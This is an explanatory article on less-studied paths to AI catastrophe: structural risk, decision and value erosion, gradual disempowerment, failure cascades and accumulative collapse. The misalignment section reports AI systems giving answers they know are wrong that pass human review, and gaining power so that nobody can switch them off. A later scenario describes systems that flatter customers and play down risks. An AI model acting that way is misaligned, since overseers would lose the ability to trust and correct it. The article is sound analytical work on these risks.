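# Structural risks, eroding decisions and values, and cascading failures: less-studied paths from advanced AI to catastrophe

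## What structural risk means and how it differs from misalignment

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of harm that arises from incentives, institutions and the balance of power, and that can't be blamed on any one actor or faulty system. In most accounts of AI disaster, the cause is either a machine that malfunctions or a person who misuses it. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how societies make decisions about AI, introduced the idea of structural risk because those two explanations leave out much of the effect that earlier technologies had on the societies that adopted them.

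The worst outcome considered in this literature is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. People worry most about transformative AI, which would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. No structural catastrophe of existential scale has happened with AI, so the case for taking it seriously rests on arguments, models, experiments and smaller events.

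### Accidents, misuse and structure

In 2019, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where systems behave in unintended ways. A fraudster faking a voice is an example of misuse, and a self-driving car misreading the road is an example of an accident. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and therefore on remedies that act on that step, such as ethical guidelines, punishment for culprits, and more reliable engineering. They proposed adding a structural perspective to the existing two.

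When misuse or an accident causes harm, some agent, such as a criminal or an engineer, could have made that harm much less likely by behaving differently. The structural perspective, by contrast, assumes that in many situations changing any one agent's behaviour would have left the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

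Dafoe later used the example of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to name a person or company whose negligence or malice explains these outcomes. The engines worked, and commuters, carmakers and generals had ordinary reasons for using them. Blitzkrieg fits less well, since somebody chose to invade, but invasion was more tempting because military advantage had generally shifted towards fast attack, a shift nobody chose.

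Technology and people's incentives influence each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate technology's effect on incentives with the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or hardly at all. On one prominent reading, this helped to bring on a war that many participants entered for defensive reasons, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. AI could similarly change incentives in nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helps a state track its rival's missiles and submarines, the rival has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. This could happen without an AI system firing any weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

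Incentives also shape how people build and use technology. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Commentators first blamed the vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) extends this reasoning to the companies that build advanced AI. It argues, by analogy with three historical disasters, that an organisation can complete every model evaluation and every red-teaming exercise (a staged attack on one's own system) and still drift towards failure, because the pressures work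 through those same procedures.

Structural risk was first presented as a perspective, but later work moved towards a definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Dafoe, defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The Uber crash doesn't count as a structural harm under this definition, because the pedestrian would probably have lived if the engineers had left the brake on. Yet the engineers were under real pressure, and another team might well have made the same choice. A sensible reading is that structure affects how often such crashes happen, even when a particular crash is someone's fault.

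Kyle Kilian, of the Transformative Futures Institute, offers a wider scheme. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sorts structural risks into three classes:

- Causes in society that exist before the AI hazard appears. A company releases a model before it has finished testing because a competitor is close behind.
- Causes in AI systems that change society. Kilian's main example is the recommendation algorithm on social media, which is widely believed to have shifted users' preferences towards more extreme and more predictable content.
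- Feedback loops between the two. Companies speed up to stay ahead of each other, governments see a strategic contest and invest, and the investment intensifies the competition between companies.

Kilian concedes that this is a chicken-and-egg classification, since each class feeds the others. A bigger problem is that it is so broad. One of its examples of a cause in AI systems is a person who uses AI to design a biological weapon, which nearly everyone else would call misuse. AI does lower the barrier for such a person, and that is a change in structure, but a concept broad enough to include this case excludes little. Kilian in fact holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings.

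Other classifications include the same idea under other names. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists an "environmental/structural" cause, meaning AI races, alongside intentional, accidental and internal causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, where "systemic" refers to widespread deployment across society and the economy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also uses "systemic", for collective effects that can occur without any AI system behaving badly. In practice, "systemic" and "structural" cover many of the same cases, though "systemic" describes how widely a harm spreads and "structural" describes what produces it.

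### Four pathways and how they connect

Structural risk, as defined at the start, is the broadest of four pathways this literature describes. The other three are more specific processes that structural pressures often drive.

Decision erosion means that people lose the power, the skill or the standing to make decisions that matter. The term is a working label without a settled definition. Most writers speak of loss of agency or of disempowerment, and they do not all mean the same thing. Kilian uses three related ideas: "creeping optimization", in which algorithms gradually take more control because they are efficient; "decision homogenization", in which people's choices start to follow the same patterns; and "erosion", the decline of human expertise and institutional checks. Power, skill and standing can be lost separately. A judge who must follow a program's recommendation has lost power.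 One who may overrule it but no longer knows how to assess a case has lost skill. One whose colleagues treat every departure from the recommendation as a blunder has lost standing, even if the rules allow such departures.

Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for what happens when competition rewards those who give up something of value, until that value is rare or gone. He generalises from the familiar worry that developers in a highly competitive technology race will cut corners on safety when it slows them down. He argues that the same should hold for anything else people care about that gets in the way of winning. His possible present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. These examples are open to challenge. Consumers, for instance, willingly gave up much of their privacy in return for cheap services, and governments that faced no competitor took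 much more. Competition can even protect a value, as it does when carmakers compete for parents who will pay extra for a safer car. Competition therefore erodes a value only when there is a real trade-off between that value and success, and anyone who predicts value erosion has to show that the trade-off exists.

In a failure cascade, one failure causes others in connected systems, and the total damage far exceeds that of the first. Shah and colleagues describe a failure that could start one, though they use the example for a different purpose. An AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They call this a mistake, and consider severe harm from AI mistakes significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment because standard safety engineering deals with mistakes well. Their judgement concerns harm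 that follows directly from a short series of outputs. Most of the harm in a cascade is indirect, and depends on what else was connected to the line and how long those systems can run without it.

Kilian's discussion of intelligence agencies suggests how the pathways could combine. Agencies collect far more data than their analysts can read and fear that rivals will process theirs faster, so they have a very strong incentive to adopt AI. Analysts then start working on whatever patterns the system picks out and deferring to outputs whose reasoning they cannot inspect, until it is unclear whether the government or the software is setting priorities. The scenario can be extended beyond Kilian's account. Considering rival hypotheses takes time, so an agency that fears being slow has a reason to stop doing it. If allied and hostile agencies all use similar systems, several may misread the evidence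 in the same way at once, with few people left who have the practice to catch the error. Kilian does expect trust between allied services to weaken. All this is conjecture, and Kilian reports no agency in which it has happened.

A cascade can start without structural pressure, for example from an ordinary bug in a company that faces no competition, and decision erosion may result from convenience alone. Structural pressure worsens both mainly by making it expensive to hold back on automation. A hospital or bank that keeps its manual procedures pays for them every year but benefits only in the rare year when the software fails.

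### The misalignment-centred account

Most technical safety research locates the danger in a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Developers shape a system by reinforcing behaviour that looks right to them, but the goals it learns may match their intentions in training and depart from them later. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at human level, and they expect supervision to become harder as the gap between system and supervisor widens. They give the example of a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny, although the system knows they are wrong. They also think it plausible that AI will speed up AI research, which could leave very little calendar time to notice and correct a problem. In the worst case, a misaligned system gains so much power that nobody can stop it. This account is useful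 because it describes how the failure happens and developers can act on it, first through training and oversight, then through monitoring and access controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider. It also applies without competition or carelessness, since a single cautious developer with no rivals could still get the goals wrong.

| Pathway | Who causes the harm | How fast it comes | Is a faulty AI needed? | Where one could intervene | Point of no return |
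|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | An AI system with unintended goals | Possibly very fast, if AI speeds up AI research | Yes | Training, oversight, monitoring, access controls | Nobody can correct the system or switch it off |
| Structural risk | Many actors who respond to shared incentives | Slow build-up, sometimes a sudden trigger | No | Laws, liability, treaties, shared norms | No actor can afford to step back, and joint agreement is out of reach |
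| Decision erosion | Users and institutions that hand over one task after another | Years to generations | No | Training for staff, real authority to overrule | People lack the skill or the standing to take decisions back |
| Value erosion | Competitors who give up a value, and whoever rewards them | Probably decades | No | Limits on what competitors may trade away | Those who still hold the value lack the power to restore it |
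| Failure cascade | A first fault, plus the connections around it | Minutes to months once it starts | A fault somewhere, though not necessarily in an AI | Backups, diversity of systems, ways to disconnect | Damage outruns the capacity to repair |

The speeds in the table are rough judgements, and some of the best-known stories of AI catastrophe belong in several rows. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 forum post that Sam Clarke wrote with Jess Whittlestone, points to scenarios in which competent people without ill will gradually hand control to ever more advanced systems because they can't otherwise stay economically and militarily competitive. The systems in those stories are misaligned, so better alignment techniques would help, but so would an agreement that removed the pressure to hand over control.

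The kind of intervention a risk needs affects who can address it. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks outside the scope of their paper because each one tends to need its own approach, and because the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to create. They add that some technical work still helps, because if developers can align a model to an arbitrary target, regulators can require models to meet standards that would otherwise be unenforceable.

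### The dispute over the categories

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) asked other researchers to stop using "accident" and "misuse" as a pair. These are the two older categories to which structural risk was added. Krueger argues that "accident" suggests an effect nobody could have predicted, when the danger is painfully obvious and people are failing to take it seriously, and that "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects that somewhat selfish people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, in the way that climate change is.

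Rohin Shah, who later became the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that the words have the opposite connotations. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, but he thought "structural" implies that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger granted that this was a good point about rhetoric but still thought "structural" described reality better. He worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

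Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, defended a narrower distinction in the same discussion, between an AI doing what its designers specifically intended and an AI doing something they never wanted. He argued that newcomers tend to assume any talk of AI catastrophe is about villains, and that researchers need a way to correct them. But he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover every case. His counterexample was a war in which both sides use AI as intended and humanity dies in the crossfire.

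This disagreement is partly about definitions, but the more important question is whether "structural" names a kind of risk at all. Clarke and Whittlestone had argued the year before that it is primarily a perspective that can be applied to any risk, including accidents and misuse. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural, and Krueger's "large majority" has no clear meaning. We could instead ask how much structural causes contribute to a given risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it. In a later comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, one of its authors went further and called the categories mostly an unnecessary abstraction, since failures can come from ill intent, incompetence or incentives, and often from a complicated mixture of all three. A reply pointed to the finer scale lawyers use, which runs from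 intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident.

The comment is more convincing about how to explain a single disaster. The Uber crash involved both incompetence and incentives, so putting it in one category would leave out part of the explanation. But when choosing remedies, it is still useful to ask, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe do, whether the danger would have gone away if one actor had behaved better. If not, making developers more careful will not be enough to prevent it.

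### Direct causes and risk factors

How much a piece of evidence can prove also depends on whether it concerns a direct cause of existential catastrophe or a risk factor. A direct cause brings about extinction or permanent loss itself. A risk factor, the philosopher Toby Ord's term, makes such a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. That a risk factor acts indirectly is no reason to neglect it. Dafoe makes a comparison with cancer, where policies that reduce smoking can do more good than investment in chemotherapy.

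Most structural risks are risk factors in this sense. If AI undermines the security of nuclear arsenals and a war follows, the weapons are the direct cause of the deaths. Competition between developers is the clearest example of a risk factor, and researchers use formal models of races to study when it reduces safety. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats race dynamics as increasing every kind of AI risk, so less racing should help prevent both AI takeover and human misuse. A decline in democracies' ability to deliberate would also be a risk factor, since a public that cannot agree on facts is less likely to govern a dangerous technology well.

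Decision erosion and value erosion are harder to classify. They could be direct causes if the loss became permanent, which writers on gradual disempowerment claim is possible without an AI takeover. If people can recover what they lost, both are risk factors. Similarly, a failure cascade is a direct cause if it leads to a collapse from which societies never recover, and a risk factor if it leads to a disaster that leaves them weaker for the next shock. Writers on accumulative risk and polycrisis are mainly concerned with the second case.

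Showing that something is a direct cause of catastrophe takes more evidence than showing that it is a risk factor. A risk factor only has to raise the probability of some catastrophe, and ordinary evidence about accidents, skills or markets can help show that. For a direct cause, one must also show that the damage would be permanent and would reach most of humanity, which no record of a smaller failure can establish alone. Estimates of structural risk and misalignment risk can also overlap. If companies race, one of them releases a misaligned system too early, and the system causes a catastrophe, a forecaster may count the event under misalignment, structural risk, or both. Percentages for the separate pathways can therefore add up to more than the total risk, because some catastrophes are counted twice.

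## Arguments that people could lose influence without any AI takeover

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system seizing power. People and organisations hand over one task after another to AI, usually for sensible reasons, until what people want has little effect on what happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a full argument and claims that the outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

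That claim depends on the loss of influence being permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding standard. People would have to lose the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules under which AI operates, and every realistic way of regaining that ability would have to disappear for good. A country that automates its tax office but can still vote to rehire the clerks has lost very little of that ability.

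### Forerunners

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar loss of influence in a 2019 post, *What failure looks like*. He doubted that catastrophe would come from a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. In one of his scenarios, people use AI to pursue things they can measure, such as profits or reported crime, because it is easier to train a system on these than on what people care about. The measurements improve while society slowly loses the ability to control its direction. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Christiano as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, but a commenter discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong pointed out that his post also contains a sudden scenario. Christiano's doubts were mainly about AI abilities arriving unexpectedly.

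Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction, though no single person or machine is the cause. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that continues regardless of who fills the roles in it. Competitive pressure to produce is an example, because if one company refuses to automate, a rival automates and takes its customers.

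*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) later included such cases in a taxonomy of six risk types, sorted by who is accountable. Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm from AI technology that no single institution is primarily responsible for creating. The other five types involve an identifiable creator and differ in what that creator expected or intended, from underestimating a product's impact to using it as a weapon.

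They illustrate type 1 on a global scale with the "Production Web", a story Critch told in 2021. Companies adopt software to assist managers, who find that it can do most of their work, and firms that insist on human staff can't match the automated companies' prices. For years nearly everyone benefits. Automated companies prefer to deal with each other because they get answers faster, and eventually firms in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing supply one another without needing anything from people. By the time people agree that these companies are using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down without years of hardship.

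Nobody in the story wants this outcome. But the companies' software learned its goals by imitating business leaders, and those goals turn out to conflict with human survival, so a sceptic can read the Production Web as ordinary misalignment spread over many firms. Kulveit and colleagues later faced the same objection.

### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. People maintain this partly through explicit control, by voting, passing laws, striking and choosing where to spend their money. They argue that institutions' dependence on people matters more. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and beliefs need believers, so an institution that treats people badly enough damages itself. No society has ever done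 without human work, so it is hard to tell how much of what we credit to elections and markets comes from this dependence.

AI could end institutions' dependence on people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. AI may compete with people in nearly all cognitive work, including the jobs they would otherwise move to. People's explicit control over institutions would then weaken too. Companies without workers wouldn't face strikes, consumers with less income would have less influence over what companies make, and legislators who rely on AI to draft and interpret laws may no longer understand the laws they pass. AI would also make institutions better at pursuing whatever they already reward, including things that are bad for people.

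People could lose economic influence if AI lowers their wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP in the United States, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour, so most production serves people who earn their money by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages fall, households account for less of total spending, and companies have less reason to make what households want. A firm that keeps close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than its competitors. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an intermediate stage, in which workers first lose out to teams of people and AI assistants. If the assistants distort their teammates' judgement, important work could drift away from human values while humans are still nominally doing it.

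People could grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment". In what they call "absolute disempowerment", automated firms outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

The cultural version of the argument treats ideas as competitors that spread from mind to mind. An ideology that ruined its followers used to be limited in how far it could spread, because it needed living followers to pass it on. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly consume what circulates, an idea can spread widely while it destroys the people who believe it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and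 the text entered the training data of later models. Some of those models, from other companies, would adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and people did much of the spreading because they found it fascinating, so the example shows that AI systems can pass on a cultural pattern but not that they can sustain one without people.

Citizens could lose influence over the state if it no longer depended on taxing their earnings. A government funded by those taxes has reasons to educate its citizens and avoid provoking them. Rentier states, which are funded mainly by oil or similar income, have less need to listen to their citizens because they can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Taxes on AI profits could put other governments in the same position. Automated police and armies would remove a further check, because a ruler would no longer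 need people willing to carry out orders.

Rentier states are the best historical evidence in the argument, but they support a weaker conclusion than Kulveit and colleagues draw. Norway was a stable democracy before it became an oil exporter, and it still is. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich countries court them because they vote. Institutions can evidently serve people they don't need, at least for a while. A defender could answer that Norway's oil never replaced its police or civil servants, and that workers support pensions partly because they expect to receive one. Every past society has depended on human work overall, so history can't settle what would happen without it.

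Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to correct problems in the economy or culture only moves the problem. If wages collapse, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Similarly, a state strong enough to protect people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they read. Companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising against such measures, as tobacco companies did for decades.

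The same links could also work in people's favor. Voters who still have power could use the state to protect their incomes, and secure incomes would help them keep their power. The argument therefore needs a reason why these links would spread harm more easily than help. *Gradual Disempowerment* relies mainly on competition, arguing that in every domain, those who hand more to AI gain on those who hand over less. How strong that pressure would be is an open question, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also challenges the mechanisms in such gradual scenarios.

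### A model of who decides

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the US research organisation RAND, have tried to make this kind of loss measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their central concept is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

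In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three people from five. The table shows how these coalitions change as AI systems replace human members.

| Members | All human | Two humans, one AI | One human, two AIs | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four humans, one AI | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
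| Three humans, two AIs | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two humans, three AIs | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The first replacement removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, although humans still hold four of the five seats. With three humans and two AIs, the humans can carry a decision on their own only if they all agree. After the next replacement, the two remaining humans can't carry a decision without an AI, while the three AIs can carry one without a human. A minimal coalition still has three members throughout, so tracking only its size would not reveal this change.

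These counts assume five independent voters. Suppose instead that the AIs are copies of one model and always vote the same way. In the committee with two AIs, the copies then need only one human ally. Two humans never form a coalition with just one AI, because the other copy votes with them too. The four remaining ways to win are all three humans together, or both copies with any one of the humans. In the committee with three AIs, the copies have a majority by themselves, so one model decides every vote and the other nine coalitions never form. Real copies can disagree when they work from different instructions or documents, so they would not always vote together, but a useful count has to include the number of independent judgements as well as the number of seats.

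Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which people lose their say. Human disenfranchisement means fewer humans take part, while AI enfranchisement means AI systems gain decision-making power. Each replacement in the table combines the two, but they can also occur separately. If a committee of five humans loses two members, a majority needs two votes instead of three. If two AIs join the original five humans, a majority needs four votes, and only five of the 35 possible four-vote majorities are all human.

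The remaining route, agenda control, is harder to detect. Suppose five humans vote on a shortlist that an AI system drew up from forty proposals. Although every coalition on the committee is human, the five can't adopt a proposal that the system dropped, even if they would all have preferred it, so they aren't decisive for that proposal. An observer could discover this only by looking at what the system left out. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three routes because people wouldn't know about the excluded options.

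In the formal model's end state, one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The committee with three copies of the same AI model has reached that state. The danger depends on who is in the coalition and whether others can get back in. We can't tell from the end state alone who holds power or whether there is reason to worry, since a jury that must be unanimous also has exactly one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors.

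Boudreaux thinks that people could not regain influence because AI systems in control would have to hand power back, people might by then lack the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. These reasons are practical and do not follow from the mathematics. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in high-stakes decisions. Boudreaux would also track how often people overrule AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. A fall in the rate of overruling is ambiguous, because it could mean that people have stopped thinking or that the recommendations have improved.

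### Whether faithful AI would prevent it

Researchers use the term single-single alignment for an AI system that does what one person or organisation wants and tells them the truth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the LessWrong discussion that gradual disempowerment would be implausible if every system were aligned in this way and aligned systems cost little more than others. People would ask their AI what a proposed arrangement would lead to, and would choose something else if the answer was that they would end up powerless. He thinks this requires no public spirit, because shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their power for selfish reasons.

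The authors' side conceded that the paper had not directly addressed this objection. They answered that much depends on how hard it is to coordinate, and that if it is very hard, people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one author claimed that even fully aligned personal AIs wouldn't necessarily solve collective action problems, where each party gains by doing what harms the group. The author imagined neighbouring states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomats. The diplomats might negotiate a truce, but they might also race to make commitments they can't take back, or the less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing out later. The author was unsure, and thought the answer depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

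Past agreements suggest that the cost of acting matters at least as much as the quality of the warning. Governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer within a few years of discovering the ozone hole, helped by the prospect of affordable substitutes. Warnings about carbon dioxide were also sound, but emissions kept rising for decades because cutting them cost far more. AI advisers could make agreements easier to find and enforce, but governments would still have to bear the cost of any large sacrifice.

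A LessWrong commenter who sided with the authors described the problem as a contest between two teams of people and AIs. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible within a week. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its humans must stay in charge. The stronger team survives, so Team A wins, but its humans are no longer in control. Greenblatt asked why only one team should survive. He thought the real disagreement was whether keeping humans in charge puts a team at a one-time disadvantage or a continuing one.

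In a hypothetical example, two teams, A and B, start with equal resources. If both grow at the same rate and B gives up a tenth of its resources once, B keeps about 47% of the total indefinitely. If A instead grows by 30% a year and B by 20%, B's share falls to 31% after ten years and below 2% after fifty. Even 2% of an enormous economy might keep people comfortable, but they would have little say over the rest.

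People can stay in charge with little effort if that only means owning the profits and letting a trusted AI do everything else. It takes continuing effort if they have to check decisions or verify every new system before trusting it. Because competitors can skip the verification, good alignment techniques would not remove the pressure to skip it too unless people could also easily confirm that the techniques had worked.

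Warnings also help only if people are willing to listen. Steven Byrnes, who set out both sides without settling on either, called the pessimistic idea a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI built to satisfy people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. Someone may prefer to keep a cherished belief or avoid causing trouble, and an AI that respects this is still serving its user, even if things end badly. Another commenter borrowed a milder view from Christiano, that people who ignore good advice lose influence to those who take it, so humanity keeps control through the people who listen. This is plausible for investments, where each person can act alone, but much less so for a treaty, which can fail if half of the decision-makers refuse to take part.

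AI systems can cause harm even when they serve their users perfectly. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* gives the example of an agency overwhelmed by a million coherent submissions that all follow the rules. Each sender gets what they asked for, but the combined volume makes it harder for the agency to listen to anyone.

So far "user" has meant a person, but companies and governments deploy many of the most important systems. The paper predicts that these systems will serve the institution, whose interests match those of its members less closely than they appear to. Greenblatt finds it hard to believe that people at the top would let an AI serve the organisation instead of them. Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, replied that leaders often serve the institutions they nominally run, and that they can keep formal power after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's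 name, though he has no real say over the money. A critic answered that English kings lost their power through civil war, an execution and the threat of more violence, which is closer to a takeover than to a gradual loss of influence.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is the most detailed criticism. He accepts that most people could lose influence, but thinks the convincing versions of the argument either need misaligned AI or leave power with a small human elite. He points out that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. By his count, only dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies. With truthful AI, they would see their disempowerment coming, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved are about a tenth as likely as extreme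 concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. On LessWrong, another critic asked for a concrete story explaining how shareholders lose their purchasing power and why no politician wins an election by promising to stop people from starving.

Defenders replied that owners keep their capital only as long as a state enforces their rights, and that people without wages have nothing to fall back on if the state stops enforcing them. They also thought that some leaders would knowingly accept staying rich and powerful for a century even if their AI took over afterwards. These replies suggest how the elite could lose power, but they don't show that this is likely.

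Davidson himself constructed a stronger version of the argument. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Some people still insist on truthful AI, but they use less AI and fall behind. None of the systems seeks power, but they are mildly misaligned and stay that way because customers like them. Davidson doubts that this state would last, since people could set millions of capable AI systems to work on alignment.

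Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit agrees that gradual disempowerment would not occur if AI did what humanity would want after full reflection. He thinks it could occur if AI did what its developers want and approve of, and resolved conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. Davidson is much less worried even under this weaker standard, so agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute.

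Davidson has the better case that some humans would keep power if alignment were solved. But everyone else could still lose influence, because a truthful adviser can tell people this is happening without giving them any means to stop it. Whether permanent rule by a small elite would be an existential catastrophe depends on values as well as facts. One commenter on Mowshowitz's review thought that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if only a single billionaire and his followers survived to enjoy it, and another found that view disgusting.

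Handing decisions to AI could also be good for people. Davidson argues that a well-aligned system might decide better than we do, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity keeps control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Counting decisive coalitions can't capture this on its own, because the count is the same whether an AI member votes as citizens wish or ignores them.

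Davidson would leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, since a slow process gives people time to study it and to use better AI against it. That is reasonable if people notice the harm while they can still reverse it. Boudreaux worries that losing influence may feel like convenience until the skills and institutions needed to reverse the loss are gone, and Mowshowitz notes that a "gradual" process could still take only a few years.

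## Arguments that many smaller harms could add up to collapse

People could lose influence in a society that keeps working and even grows richer, but catastrophe could also come through a society's breakdown. Accumulative risk is the danger that many smaller harms weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived brings it down. Kasirzadeh (2024) set out this hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and contrasted it with what she calls decisive risk.

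### Decisive and accumulative risk

A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. The standard example is a system told to make as many paperclips as possible, which takes over the world's factories and removes the people who might switch it off. Toby Ord regards every true existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh thinks this framing makes a slower route to catastrophe easy to miss.

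On the slower route, many ordinary AI systems each do limited damage in their own part of society. The damage spreads through connections between them, such as from a bank's trading software to the firms that borrow from the bank, and each disruption leaves economic, political or military institutions less able to absorb the next. Society withstands the growing strain until it crosses a threshold and suddenly collapses. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think this route less plausible than the decisive one, though she gives no probability for either.

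She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor but the total isn't. The comparison is imperfect because people can repair some social harms, while much of the carbon dioxide we emit stays in the air for centuries whatever we do. For example, a hacked company can patch its software, and a newspaper fooled by a forged video can learn to check for forgeries. Smaller social harms add up only if they arrive faster than people repair them, or if they damage people's ability to make repairs.

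### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the slower route with a thought experiment set in 2040. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, AI assistants run much of daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over the internet.

First, people use AI to manipulate others with forged videos and propaganda tailored to each recipient, until rational public debate is nearly impossible. Someone who has fallen for one false story is easier to fool with the next, because the AI systems adapt to how each person responds.

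Criminals then break into household devices to steal identities, and link the devices into networks that can attack power grids. Small private laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Forgeries also reach private life, so people can no longer trust messages that seem to come from friends.

Surveillance spreads through democracies as well as dictatorships. Kasirzadeh cites precedents, including the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups in Poland. People change their behaviour merely because someone might be watching, and they stop trusting the institutions that watch them.

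By then the economy is unstable too. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, too fast for workers to retrain, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Companies resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income. Automated traders amplify each other's market swings. The world has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, with separate technology and finance.

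The last harm is the infringement of rights. AI systems collect personal data so routinely that little privacy remains. People censor themselves, and discriminatory profiling subjects some of them to scrutiny they can do little to contest.

The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Blackouts shut down essential services, and financial markets crash. Riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Once-minor faults in AI systems now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments busy with their own emergencies can't organise a joint response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse beyond recovery.

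The scenario shows well how one harm could remove the remedy for another. It illustrates accumulation less convincingly because its trigger is so large. The hypothesis is that a modest disturbance could make a weakened society collapse, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy one. A better test would compare how much worse the world of 2040 would cope with the same shock than a world without the five harms. The harms also overlap, since the sections on surveillance and on rights describe much the same loss of privacy.

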